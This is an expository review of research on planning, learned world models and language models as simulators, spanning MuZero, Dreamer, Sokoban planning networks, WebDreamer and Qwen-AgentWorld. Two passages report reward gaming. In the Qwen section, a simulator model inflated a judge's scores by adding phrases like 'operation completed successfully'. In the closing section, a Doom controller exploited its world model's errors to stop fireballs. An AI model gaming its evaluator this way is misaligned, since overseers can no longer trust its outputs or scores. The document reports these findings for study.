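Search helped mostly during training. Using it there both to choose actions and to train the policy network raised the median from 46.7% to 90.3%, and using it in the tests as well added less than ten points. A search compares several actions from the same situation, so it can correct the network more precisely than the outcome of the one action the agent took. An agent that picks better actions in training also reaches situations that a weaker player would rarely see, which gives it better data. The policy network learns from both, and by the end of training it probably picks the same action as the search in most situations, so searching again in the tests changes little.

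The tasks differed in which of the two training uses they needed. In Sokoban, an agent that used search only for its targets scored 69%, while one that used it only to pick training actions scored zero. The pattern reversed in Hero, where the agent that searched only to pick training actions scored 109%, beating full MuZero. In Acrobot, search for targets alone achieved nothing until the researchers also trained the model to reconstruct observations. They concluded that the original model had been too poor to trace rewards back to earlier actions.

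Acrobot and Go were also the two tasks where search during testing mattered a great deal. Without it, the Acrobot agent scored 203 points instead of 620, and the Go agent won 40% of its games instead of 72% against Pachi, a program that plays at a strong amateur level. Hamrick and colleagues did not isolate the cause. Go probably has too many positions for a network to learn the right reply to each, so the agent gains from searching ahead from the current one. Deeper search trees during training also helped more consistently in Go than in any other task. In Acrobot, rewards are rare and balancing leaves little room for error, so a search that corrects a slightly wrong first guess could make a large difference.

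### Shallow searches and unreliable values

Shallow searches were enough to help in training. When Hamrick and colleagues limited the tree to two steps, the agents still learned reasonable policies, even in Sokoban and Go, and deeper trees made the Minipacman agent worse. In Ms. Pacman, the agent learned well with two simulations per decision. More simulations helped in every task up to a point, but too many often hurt performance.

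The researchers also gave trained agents more search than they had used in training, in every task except Go. At 625 simulations per decision, the median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than with the usual number. Errors in the model may have built up over longer rollouts. But replacing the model with the real game's simulator raised scores by a median of only about 2 points, so the model was not the only thing limiting the benefit of more search.

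Performance collapsed when the agent planned with breadth-first search, which tries every action at each depth before going deeper, even when the search used the real simulator. This search ignores the policy prior and picks the action with the highest estimated value. In Sokoban, trying each of the five possible actions once and choosing the one with the highest estimated value was much worse than following the policy network. The value function was trained mostly on situations that the policy tends to reach, so its estimates for unusual actions were unreliable. A search that tries every action is likely to find one whose value is overestimated.

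This also limits what planning can do in unfamiliar places. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. With the learned model, search helped very slightly up to 125 simulations and then hurt performance. Search with the real simulator helped more, particularly for agents that had seen few mazes, but the agents' scores still levelled off far below those of agents trained on the new kind of maze. Even with a perfect simulator, an agent needs good estimates of how much each position is worth.

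These tests measured final scores after long training, mostly in deterministic tasks where the agent could see everything. They did not measure how much planning reduces the amount of real experience an agent needs.

### How far MuZero's model can be trusted

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023, revised 2024) examined the model itself. The team trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where a cart has to balance a pole, 30 on a deterministic version of the landing game Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the same actions earned in the real environment.

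When the agent behaved as usual, the model's predictions were close to perfect for a step or two, but the errors grew with each further step. The researchers also tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two games, and the errors tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also very inaccurate at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. MuZero is trained for value equivalence, but its models did not achieve it even for the policy that had collected their data.

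To find out how much this hampers planning, He and colleagues replaced the value network's estimates in the search with random rollouts in the model. In some tests, they also replaced the policy prior with equal probabilities for all actions. Without the prior, searching in the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

Besides saving time, the prior evidently keeps the search where the model is accurate. It favours actions that the agent has often taken, and the model has had the most training on those. In Cart Pole, the researchers measured the model's errors along the paths that the search explored, and the errors were smaller with the learned prior than with equal probabilities. But the search therefore rarely explores unfamiliar actions, even though one of them might be better than anything the agent has tried.

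In all three games, the full MuZero agent played substantially better throughout training than its policy network alone. Some of this improvement may come from the value network, which full MuZero also uses during its search. That would partly explain the apparent conflict with the small gain that Hamrick and colleagues found. When He and colleagues replaced the value network with random rollouts but kept the prior, the learned model still improved on the policy network in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, given enough simulations, though by much less than the true model did. It brought no improvement in Breakout.

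The timing and the tasks differ too. Hamrick and colleagues measured agents at the end of training, when their networks may already have learned most of what a search could find. This explanation was suggested by He and colleagues, although they also saw gains late in training. And a median across eight tasks does not show the large loss in Acrobot, which involves balancing, as Cart Pole does. The two sets of results are consistent if search before each move helps most where the policy network still makes mistakes that a short, familiar rollout can reveal.

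### Strong players with weak simulators

Dreamer has no search to switch off, but its actor learns only from imagined rollouts, so one might expect a strong Dreamer agent to contain a good simulator. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this with DreamerV3 and four other agents that train in learned models: DIAMOND, TWISTER, Simulus and STORM.

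They trained each agent in the usual way, with 100,000 steps of real experience. They then froze its world model, discarded the policy and trained a new one from scratch inside the model, using the agent's own learning method. Finally, the new policy played 20 episodes of the real game. In Pong, the first side to reach 21 points wins, so scores range from −21 to 21.

| Agent | Original policy | New policy trained in the frozen model |
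|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Four of the original agents won easily, but every new policy lost on average, and the one trained in STORM's model lost every point. The researchers repeated the test on 26 Atari games with all the agents except DIAMOND, which required too much compute. The new policies did worse in 23 games for DreamerV3, 22 for TWISTER, 22 for Simulus and all 26 for STORM. Each result comes from a single training run, but such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

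The pictures stayed consistent when the original policies played inside their own models. But when Lu and colleagues put in a policy that had learned in the real Pong, the ball vanished in DreamerV3's model and reversed direction for no reason in Simulus's. In STORM's model, the paddle didn't respond properly to the controls.

Lu and colleagues suggest that the models work as "local data augmentors", producing extra practice close to what the agent is already doing. During normal training, new experience from the real game keeps correcting the model in the situations the current policy reaches, so the model never has to be accurate about the whole game at once. A new policy trained in the frozen model gets no such corrections.

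If this explanation is right, freezing the model partway through training should hurt the original agents too. The researchers froze it at three points and continued training to one and a half times the usual length. DreamerV3's score fell from 1.0 to between −19 and −21, and DIAMOND's from 20.8 to between 11.4 and 16.2. TWISTER also did worse. But Simulus scored higher with a frozen model, and STORM did badly only when the freeze came early, so continual correction is only part of the explanation.

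Another reason may be that the models' training gives too little weight to small objects. Lu and colleagues trained new versions on recorded games, with an extra penalty for errors in the few pixels that show the ball. For every model except STORM, policies that learned from the generated images scored between 5.8 and 12 points higher when the model was trained with the penalty than when it was trained without it, though they still lost on average.

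The rollouts still mattered to the original agents, and DreamerV3's actor trained on nothing else. But the agents' skill also depended on regular real play, so a strong agent is poor evidence that its model works on its own. Dreamer 4 did learn in a frozen model, though its policy had to stay close to what human players did.

### Planning without a separate simulator

If the model in an agent like MuZero is only reliable near familiar behaviour, it may serve a different purpose from the one its designers intended. He et al. speculate that it mainly gives the agent a more powerful network that can compute values and policies in several steps. In that case, a network with enough internal steps might learn to plan without a separate world model.

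Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, tried this in Sokoban. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. Their network has a stack of recurrent layers whose memory is laid out as a grid, like the board. The main version has three layers and runs them three times before each move. The network has no component that predicts the next state and no search procedure, and the researchers trained it with an ordinary model-free method.

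After a billion steps, the network solved 99% of a set of new levels. I2A, an agent that feeds explicit rollouts from a learned model into its policy, solved 84% in the same tests. Its developers had reported 90% under somewhat different conditions. However, a plain deep network without recurrence solved 96%, so success on these levels is weak evidence of planning.

Guez and colleagues got better evidence by giving the network extra computing time. They forced the agent to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which gave the network more passes over the same board. It then solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty, while a simpler recurrent network did not improve. The main network also performed well with seven boxes after training with four. Its success rate dropped by 3.5%, compared with a published drop of 34% for I2A.

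Explicit search still had an advantage on the hardest levels. A larger version of the network solved 80% of them in less than 48 minutes. A tree search guided by a small network of the same type solved 94%, but took ten hours.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), a later replication, found that the benefit of eight idle steps appeared within the first 70 million training steps. It then kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, probably because the network had learned to solve those without the extra time. MuZero's search may lose its value in easy tasks for the same reason.

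### Reading and changing a network's plan

Extra time could also help a network that merely applies complicated rules of thumb, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside a network of the same design in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They define planning as forming sequences of possible future actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and using the result to choose what to do.

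They started with linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all. Another predicted which way the agent would next push a box off the square, if at all. The probes used only the 32 numbers that a layer of the network stores for that square. They were far more accurate than probes that received the board itself, so the information about future moves came from the network's own computation.

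Together, the predictions for all the squares form a map of arrows that usually connects each box to a target. Bush and colleagues saw routes on these maps grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. A longer route sometimes replaced a short one that ran into an obstacle. When the agent had to wait for five steps, the maps became steadily better predictions of what it later did.

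A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so the researchers also changed the maps. They designed levels with a short and a long route to the same goal. They added the activity pattern that the probe associated with "never" to the network's memory at the squares of the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the pattern for the direction that led along it. If the network used this information to choose its moves, it should take the long route.

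When the change concerned the agent's own path, the agent solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer the researchers altered. For the path of a box, the rate was 56% to 81%. With random patterns of a similar size, the rates were 28% to 34% for the agent's path and 4% to 32% for the box's. The maps also became readable at about the stage of training when the network began to benefit from extra time.

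The evidence that the network evaluates its routes is weaker, since it rests mainly on examples in which a bad route disappears. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly fills this gap by explaining what some connections in a Sokoban network do. Certain connections encode how each move changes a position and extend a planned route one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along the route and erase its last few steps so that another route can replace it.

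So these networks plan without a separate simulator, but they seem to have learned part of one in the connections that produce the plan, even though nobody trained them to predict the next state. It is unclear how often this happens elsewhere. Sokoban has simple, local rules, and the network's grid-shaped memory suits them well. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrence and in Minipacman, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

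### Must a general agent contain a world model?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct the transition probabilities of its environment. This result counts against the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal one.

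The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that its rules never change, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the agent always sees the complete state. The agent receives a goal and its history so far, and always responds to the same input in the same way. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.1, for example, it must succeed at least 90% as often as the best possible agent.

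The proof relies on either-or questions. Suppose a robot can push a sticking door that opens with an unknown probability and closes again after each attempt. The robot must choose between two goals, and its first move shows which one it chose. It then pushes the door 100 times. If it stepped left, the door must open at most k times, and if it stepped right, more than k times. Someone can estimate the probability by repeating the question with different values of k.

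If the door opens 30% of the time, a perfect agent steps right for every k up to 29, because more than k openings is the more likely result. From k = 30 onwards, it steps left. We can read the probability from this switch at 30 out of 100 without looking inside the agent or watching it push the door. A less capable agent may switch a little early or late, where both goals are about equally likely. The same method works for every state, action and next state.

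If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ the estimate, the error is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this gives an error of at most 0.068. With δ = 0.5, the limit is still only 0.092, so an agent that often fails can reveal a fairly accurate model if it can handle long sequences of subgoals. The limit is less informative for rare events. For P = 0.001, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, it is about 0.005, five times the probability itself, so an agent can meet the theorem's conditions and have learned almost nothing about an accident that happens once in a thousand attempts.

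Richens and colleagues also proved that nothing can be learned about the transition probabilities from an agent that is perfect only at goals for the next step. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered models from trained agents, and the models' average error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The method worked well on average even though these agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption.

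Real agents rarely see the complete state, and many choose their actions partly at random. Cifuentes (2026) extended the theorem to both cases in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. The paper shows that acting randomly doesn't let an agent avoid learning about its environment, even though some problems are easier to solve with a randomised method that needs less understanding of the problem. The guarantee for random policies is looser, however, and requires δ to be below 0.5.

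As stated, the theorem also requires the agent to handle all possible goals, and the number of these grows doubly exponentially with their length. Richens and colleagues point out that their proof uses only n of these goals, but each combines a very large number of alternatives. Cifuentes found a proof that needs only goals with two alternatives, a much weaker requirement.

Even so, the theorem doesn't apply to most of the agents described so far. MuZero and the Sokoban networks learn to maximise one reward and can't take instructions such as "open a door at most 29 times". An agent with a single task can ignore much of its environment, as the work on value equivalence showed.

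Richens and colleagues also stress that their result shows only that a model can be recovered from the agent's policy, not that the agent uses one to plan. The theorem concerns only the agent's choices, so a giant table listing a good action for every goal and history would satisfy it without ever running a rollout. Bush and colleagues tested whether a network used its plan by changing the plan, and the network's behaviour changed with it.

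## Can a language model serve as the simulator?

Dreamer and MuZero have to learn from scratch what each action does. A language model, by contrast, is a neural network that has already learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous amount of text. Much of that text describes what happened after somebody did something, so the model can often predict the result of an action in an environment where it was never trained.

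To use a language model as a simulator, researchers describe states, actions and outcomes in text. For a set of blocks, the state might be "the red block is on the blue block and the hand is empty", and an action might be "pick up the red block". On a computer's command line, the action is a command and the outcome is what the screen shows next. A phone screen can be represented as a list of its buttons and boxes with their labels.

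A language world model estimates the probability of the next observation o, given the history h of earlier observations and actions, and the new action a. It produces the observation one token at a time, so this probability is a product:

p(o | h, a) = p(w₁ | h, a) × p(w₂ | h, a, w₁) × p(w₃ | h, a, w₁, w₂) × …

where w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on are the tokens of o. Each factor is an ordinary next-token prediction, so any language model can attempt the task if its prompt asks for the consequence of an action.

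A language model can be used for simulation in three main ways. It can predict outcomes in words while an agent chooses its next action. It can write the simulator as a computer program, which then runs without the model. Or it can replace the whole environment while another agent trains, generating the response to each of that agent's actions. The first two serve decision-time planning, and the third is a form of imagination training.

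### Stacking blocks in words

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early example of the first arrangement, Reasoning via Planning (RAP). RAP used a single language model with two prompts, one to judge possible moves and the other to predict what a move would do. Monte Carlo tree search, the method MuZero uses, selected which futures to explore. The usual alternative at the time was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out its steps in order. For a block puzzle, the model would list moves without describing the situations they led to or going back to try different ones.

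Suppose a red, a blue and an orange block are all on the table. The goal is to stack red on blue and orange on red in at most four moves. A program first lists the legal moves, which are picking up the red, blue or orange block. The language model is given a few solved puzzles and assigns each move a probability. Say it gives picking up orange the highest probability, because "orange on red" is part of the goal.

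RAP then prompts the language model to predict what this move changes. The model predicts that the hand now holds the orange block, which is no longer on the table, and the program updates the written state. The next move puts the orange block on the red one, and RAP generates the next predicted state in the same way.

Each move's score has two parts. One is the log probability that the language model assigned to the move. The other grows with the number of goal conditions that the predicted state meets, and becomes very large when the state meets them all. Here "orange on red" is true but "red on blue" is not, so the score is moderate.

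Red can't move with orange on top of it, and two moves are too few to repair the mistake. The search passes the low total back to the moves that led there, which lowers its estimate of picking up orange first. A later simulation picks up red instead, puts it on blue, picks up orange and puts it on red. The predicted state now meets both conditions, and RAP returns these four moves as its plan. Hao and colleagues describe a real case in which chain-of-thought prompting made the same kind of mistake and failed. RAP also made it in its first simulations, but then found a plan that avoided it.

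The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved, grouped by the number of moves in the shortest solution. LLaMA-33B is a Meta model from 2023.

| Method | 2 moves | 4 moves | 6 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, chain of thought | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| LLaMA-33B, any of ten chains correct | 23 | 7 | 0 |
| LLaMA-33B, RAP with 20 simulations | 100 | 88 | 42 |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 50 | 63 | 40 |

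Extra attempts alone don't explain the improvement, since ten chains of thought did little better than one. But RAP also had a program that listed the legal moves and compared each state with the goal, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the predicted states. RAP had no such program for school mathematics problems, where a state was the set of values worked out so far and an action was a smaller question. It solved 48.6% of these problems with ten simulations, while a majority vote among ten chains of thought solved 46.8%.

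RAP is now mainly of historical interest because newer language models write long chains of reasoning in which they try an approach and drop it if it fails, without an external search algorithm.

### Predicting a click before making it

Searching by clicking through a real website is risky because a web agent may not be able to undo an action such as submitting an order, whereas a program that stacks imaginary blocks can always go back. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced WebDreamer, which predicts the result of each click before the agent acts.

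In one example of WebDreamer, an agent on a shopping site can click "Office Products", click "Electronics" or type "Disk" into a text box. For each option, the language model GPT-4o writes a short description of what would change on the page. GPT-4o then scores each imagined result as 1 if the task would be complete, 0.5 if the agent would be on track and 0 if it would be off track. WebDreamer averages the scores over several simulations of each option. "Electronics" has the highest average, 0.8, so the agent clicks it, looks at the real page and repeats the process.

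WebDreamer completed more tasks than an agent that acts without looking ahead. On 233 tasks on private copies of three websites, the success rate rose from 17.6% to 23.6%. On 100 tasks on live websites, it rose from 26% to 37%, according to an automatic judge whose verdicts match people's about 85% of the time. On another 104 live tasks, it rose from 20.2% to 25%, a gain of only five tasks. A search that made real clicks did slightly better on the private copies, at 26.2%, because it could reset those sites and try again. But it took about ten times as long as the agent without lookahead, while WebDreamer took two to three times as long.

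To test whether GPT-4o was helping only by giving a second opinion on the options, Gu and colleagues removed the simulation and had it score each action directly. Scoring alone brought only a small improvement on the shopping tasks, so the predicted outcomes mattered. The quality of the predictions also mattered. When a much smaller model made them, WebDreamer did slightly worse than the agent without lookahead on two of the three benchmarks. After training on 3.1 million recorded web actions, the same small model came close to GPT-4o.

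WebDreamer worked best when it simulated only one step ahead. For longer rollouts, GPT-4o also had to propose the next action on the predicted page, and it often proposed a convenient one that the page did not offer. As a result, with two or three steps, every option seemed to lead towards the goal, and the scores no longer separated good clicks from bad ones.

### Choosing which futures to imagine

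Lookahead can also be wasted on easy choices. Before simulating anything, WebDreamer has the language model discard irrelevant options, sometimes leaving very few. WebDreamer did worse without this step because the extra simulations added noise.

*Tiresias* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes such a filter central to an agent that follows written instructions in driving, navigation, robotics and games. The agent's simulator generates video rather than text. The agent proposes 128 paths from the instruction alone, and a quick ranking network picks eight. The simulator generates videos of only those eight, and a second network checks how well each video fits the instruction. Simulating more paths brought diminishing returns. On a scale that combines success with closeness to the correct path, the agent scored 63 on familiar data sources and 51 on unfamiliar ones, the best overall results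 among the agents tested.

This adapts which futures the agent imagines but not how many, since it simulates eight paths even when the choice is obvious. According to *World Models: A Comprehensive Survey* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), FutureX turns on its world model only when a scene is complex enough to need it.

### A simulator written as code

Even with good filtering, predicting states in words is slow. In *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions*, Shlomi, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on simple planning puzzles, where it used about 829 tokens per query to predict the next state. A search may need thousands of such predictions. If the language model instead writes a program to predict states, it has to work out the rules only once.

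*TESS* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for household tasks in VirtualHome, a simulated home. The agent represents the home as a graph of objects, their properties and the relations between them. For each type of action, a language model writes two short Python functions. The first checks whether the action is possible. For "open", it might check that the object can be opened, is closed and is within reach. The second updates the graph with the result. A few dozen action types are enough, because opening a fridge and opening a cabinet follow the same rule.

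The language model also translates the instruction into conditions that a program can check, such as "the mug is on the table", and suggests where to look for objects the agent has not yet found. An ordinary search algorithm then runs the Python functions to find a sequence of actions that meets every condition, prioritizing the partial plans that seem closest to the goal.

In homes and tasks like those used for development, the agent completed 85.1% of tasks, compared with 55.2% for ReAct, which has a language model choose each action as it goes. The gap was wider with unfamiliar objects, at 71.4% to 21.7%. On new kinds of task, the agent completed 74.7%, about the same as the best competing system. However, that system received a full description of the home, while the agent had to explore.

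Code gives the same answer every time, and a person can read it to find mistakes. However, a wrong rule produces the same error in every rollout that uses it, and the search can guarantee a working plan only if the functions are correct. The approach also needs an environment with a small set of regular actions. No short program could predict what a search engine will return for an arbitrary query, for example. Xu and colleagues also had to explain the graph format and supply an example function by hand.

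### Environments for other agents to train in

Language models can at least attempt that kind of prediction, so they are candidates for the third arrangement. In June 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team published *Qwen-AgentWorld*, which describes two language world models covering seven domains: software tools, web search, command lines, software engineering, Android phones, web browsers and desktop computers. The models read and write everything as text, including screens.

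The team gathered more than 10 million recorded interactions from its own virtual machines, public logs and earlier agents. In the first of three training stages, the models learned to predict the recorded responses and were also trained on specialist texts in subjects such as law and medicine. Many software tools repeat the request they receive, so the team excluded most of those responses from the loss. The second stage used 7,094 examples with written reasoning to teach the models to work through an action's consequences before predicting the result.

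The third stage was reinforcement learning. The model predicted one response at a time, and another language model, the judge, scored it for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and overall quality. Programs that checked the answer supplied a tenth of the reward. They were needed because the model had learned to get higher scores from the judge by adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully" to its predictions.

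To compare simulators, the team built a benchmark of 2,170 moments from real agent runs. A model predicts the next response, and GPT-5.2 compares it with the real one. The contents of a file the agent has just written must match exactly, but any plausible timestamp is accepted. The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model scored 58.7 out of 100, GPT-5.4 58.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 56.6. A lead of less than half a point over GPT-5.4 means little, especially since the team had trained its model on the same five qualities that the benchmark scores. The models' improvement over their starting points is more informative. The larger one rose from 54.7 to 58.7, and the smaller one from 47.7 to 56.4.

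The more important test is whether agents that practise in the simulator do better in the real environment. The team tested this on web search, using invented worlds. One is set in 2030, when 430 people have moved to Mars, and the simulator writes news stories and records to match. An agent can't answer questions about such a world from memory, so it has to search. It also can't mistake the invented facts for real ones later.

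The team then tested the agent on real searches that required it to fill in tables of facts. Its score rose from 34.0% to 50.3%, compared with 45.6% for the same agent trained with a live search engine. The comparison covers one agent, one benchmark and the first 60 training steps, but the agents' behaviour helps to explain the result. The team had instructed the simulator to leave full answers out of its search summaries, so the agent learned to open more pages, going from 2.5 per task to 4.0. The agent trained on real summaries, which often contain the answer, went from 2.5 pages to 1.5. The simulator did better here because it was deliberately harder than real search, and the agent might have learned less from a more realistic one.

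Instructions of this kind also made simulated practice with software tools more effective. Without them, practice lowered the agent's score on one benchmark from 32.4% to 31.5% and raised it on another from 21.5% to 24.6%. With them, the scores rose to 36.1% and 33.8%. The instructions described the hidden contents of databases, the permissions in force and the errors to introduce. The team had derived them from successful runs with real tools, so much of the information behind the simulated practice came from real experience.

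Learning to predict can also help an agent that never runs a simulation, as Dreamer 4 showed with video. The Qwen team trained a language model only to predict responses, then tested it as an agent without further training. Its success rate on a set of command-line tasks rose from 33.3% to 39.6%. When the model wrote down what it expected to happen next, it was right 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9%.

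*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on rewards as usual, but also trains them to predict the response to each action in the same recordings. Some of each response is unpredictable, such as a random product number. The usual loss for a token with probability p is −ln p, which gives the least likely tokens the most influence on training. The researchers used 1 − p instead, which gives those tokens almost no influence. With a small model, the success rate on simulated household tasks rose from 70.0% to 77.9%. A larger model with a better learning method already succeeded on 90.8% of tasks, and prediction added only one percentage point.

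### Invented facts and lost states

A language simulator can fail because it lacks information or because it loses track of information it has. The Qwen benchmark shows the first problem. In its June 2026 results, which include some of the strongest models then available, factual accuracy was the weakest of the five qualities, and web search was the hardest domain, with a top score of 37.8 out of 100. Better reasoning is unlikely to fix this, because a model can't deduce the contents of a web page it has never read.

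Shlomi and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on puzzles with no hidden information, including Ferry, where a boat carries one car at a time, and Logistics, where trucks and planes deliver packages. They gave the model the full state and an action, and let it offer several candidates for the next state. The right one was always among them in Logistics, but only 56% of the time in Ferry. Wording can't be the main reason for this gap, because when GPT-5.4 only had to pick the true state from a list of 128, it succeeded in 44% of Ferry cases and 92% of Logistics cases.

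A small specialised network did much better, picking the right state in 99% of Ferry cases and 96% of Logistics cases, in a fraction of a millisecond each. But it had trained on other moves from the same puzzles, and on a type of puzzle it had never seen, it did little better than chance. Language models are slower and less exact, but they can make a reasonable attempt at simulating an environment without any training in it.

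Single-step errors matter more in long tasks. Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, tested agents that keep a written record of the state and update it after every action. The researchers varied how many facts an agent had to track and how strongly the facts depended on one another, and compared the record with the true state at each step. In a puzzle about moving objects between rooms and containers, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded when it had five facts to track and always failed when it had 20 or more.

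A gradual build-up of errors could also cause a drop this sharp, although Song and Cai argue that it would have produced a smoother decline and compare the drop to water that suddenly boils. If an agent gets each of 40 steps right 99% of the time, independently, it completes about 67% of its tasks, but at 90% per step it completes only about 1.5%. The researchers had also chosen this puzzle for the main experiments partly because success dropped sharply in a pilot study.

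The evidence about the order of events is stronger. It comes from failed runs near the point of collapse, in three environments and with two models. In 71% to 78% of these runs, the agent's record had become mostly wrong before its first illegal move, typically two steps earlier. The illegal move came first in at most 3% of runs. So the agents usually made reasonable choices based on an incorrect record of the situation.

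The two models in these experiments date from 2025 and 2024, and the older one, GPT-4o mini, often handled more facts. General ability therefore doesn't reliably predict where an agent will lose track. WebDreamer's invented actions are even older evidence, from GPT-4o in 2024. The newest models in any of these tests were released by June 2026, so the tests show that state-tracking failures persisted into 2026, but not how often the leading models at the end of that year still fail this way.

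### Is every language model a world model?

There is a formal sense in which all language models are world models, whether or not they predict anything well. Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, defines the state as all the text so far and an action as the choice of the next token. The transition simply adds the token to the text:

s′ = s · a

If the state is "The cat sat on the" and the action is "mat", the next state is always "The cat sat on the mat". This fits the general definition of a world model, which requires a set of states, a set of actions, a starting point and a rule for moving between states.

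The mathematics is correct, but the definition is easy to satisfy. The transition is the same for a trained language model, an untrained one and a program that types random letters. None of them has to learn it, and it can never be wrong. Everything a language model has learned is in how it chooses the next token, and under this definition that choice is a policy. Dubois acknowledges this and describes the model as both agent and simulator.

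For a language model to predict an external world, some of the tokens must stand for things the model doesn't control. Suppose the text contains a command, which the model or a user chooses, followed by a response, which the computer determines. Multiplying the probabilities of the response's tokens gives p(o | h, a), the transition probability from the start of this section. Unlike the rule for adding a token, this prediction can be wrong, and it can be checked by running the command.

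The simulator must also predict the effect of the particular action taken. Text mostly records what sensible people did, so after an unusual action a language model may still predict what usually comes next, like the maze model that trained on too few expert journeys. A good simulator also has to keep track of facts that the text last mentioned long ago, which Song and Cai's agents failed to do.

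Language models can learn to track a hidden state from text alone. The best evidence that Dubois cites comes from OthelloGPT, a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity with more than 99% accuracy. But the moves in an Othello game completely determine the board, so the text contained everything the network needed, whereas the commands typed into a computer do not reveal which files were already there.

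Dubois sees the shortage of training data as a major obstacle to moving from language models to more general world models. He estimates that about 10¹³ tokens of text are available, but only about 10⁹ recorded examples of an action and its result. The gap matters most for robots, because a software agent produces text pairing actions with results whenever it runs. This let the Qwen team collect more than 10 million recordings.

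## What happens when an agent optimises against its model's errors?

In Ha and Schmidhuber's first attempts to train a Doom player in imagination, the controller learned to exploit errors in its world model. In some rollouts, it moved in a way that kept the simulated monsters from ever firing a fireball. If a fireball did start to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving in a particular way, which is impossible in the real game.

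The controller could find these tricks partly because its input included the memory model's entire hidden state. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's internal memory. The evolution strategy favoured the controllers that survived longest, and steering the hidden state so that no fireballs appeared worked as well as dodging them.

Ha and Schmidhuber made the simulator harder to manipulate by raising its temperature, τ (tau), a setting that controls how random its predictions are. Before the memory model picks one of its weighted bell curves, it divides the logarithm of each weight by τ. Suppose a curve leading to a fireball has a weight of 10% and a curve leading to no fireball has 90%. At a temperature of 1, the weights stay the same, so the chance of a fireball is 10%. At 0.1, it falls to about 1 in 3.5 billion, and at 1.15, it rises to about 13%.

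The table shows how many frames controllers survived after training at different temperatures. The limit is 2,100 frames, and a random policy survives for 210 in the real game.

| Temperature | Average in the simulation | Average in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters never fired, whatever the controller did. Almost any controller could therefore reach the time limit without a trick, and the evolution strategy had nothing to select for. In the real game, the trained controller did no better than random play. At 1.30, the simulation was so difficult that the controller learned less, although its scores in the real game varied less between episodes.

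The controller with the highest simulated score performed worst in the real game, so simulated scores would have been a poor guide to choosing the temperature. Although the controller trained entirely in imagination, its designers needed tests in the real game to find that a simulator temperature of 1.15 worked best.

### Errors that build up without anyone looking for them

An imagined result can differ from the real one for two reasons. The model's errors accumulate along a rollout, even if the agent is only following a fixed policy. And when an agent chooses among many plans, it tends to choose ones that look better than they are because of the model's errors.

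The first process takes only a simple calculation. If a model predicts each step correctly with probability 0.99, the chance that a 100-step rollout contains no mistakes is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

For a 15-step rollout like Dreamer's, it is 0.86. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that a single mistake spoils the rollout, even if the model later recovers.

A related result doesn't need independence. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, measure the overlap between two probability distributions, which is the amount of probability they assign to the same outcomes. Suppose the model's prediction overlaps with the truth by at least 99% for every state and action. If the same policy runs in the model and in the real environment, the two distributions over states after t steps must overlap by at least 0.99ᵗ. After 100 steps, the guaranteed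 overlap is about 37%.

In a physical system, being slightly wrong is different from being completely wrong, and what matters is whether a small error grows. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives a rough formula for the error after H steps:

error ≈ εLᴴ/(L − 1)

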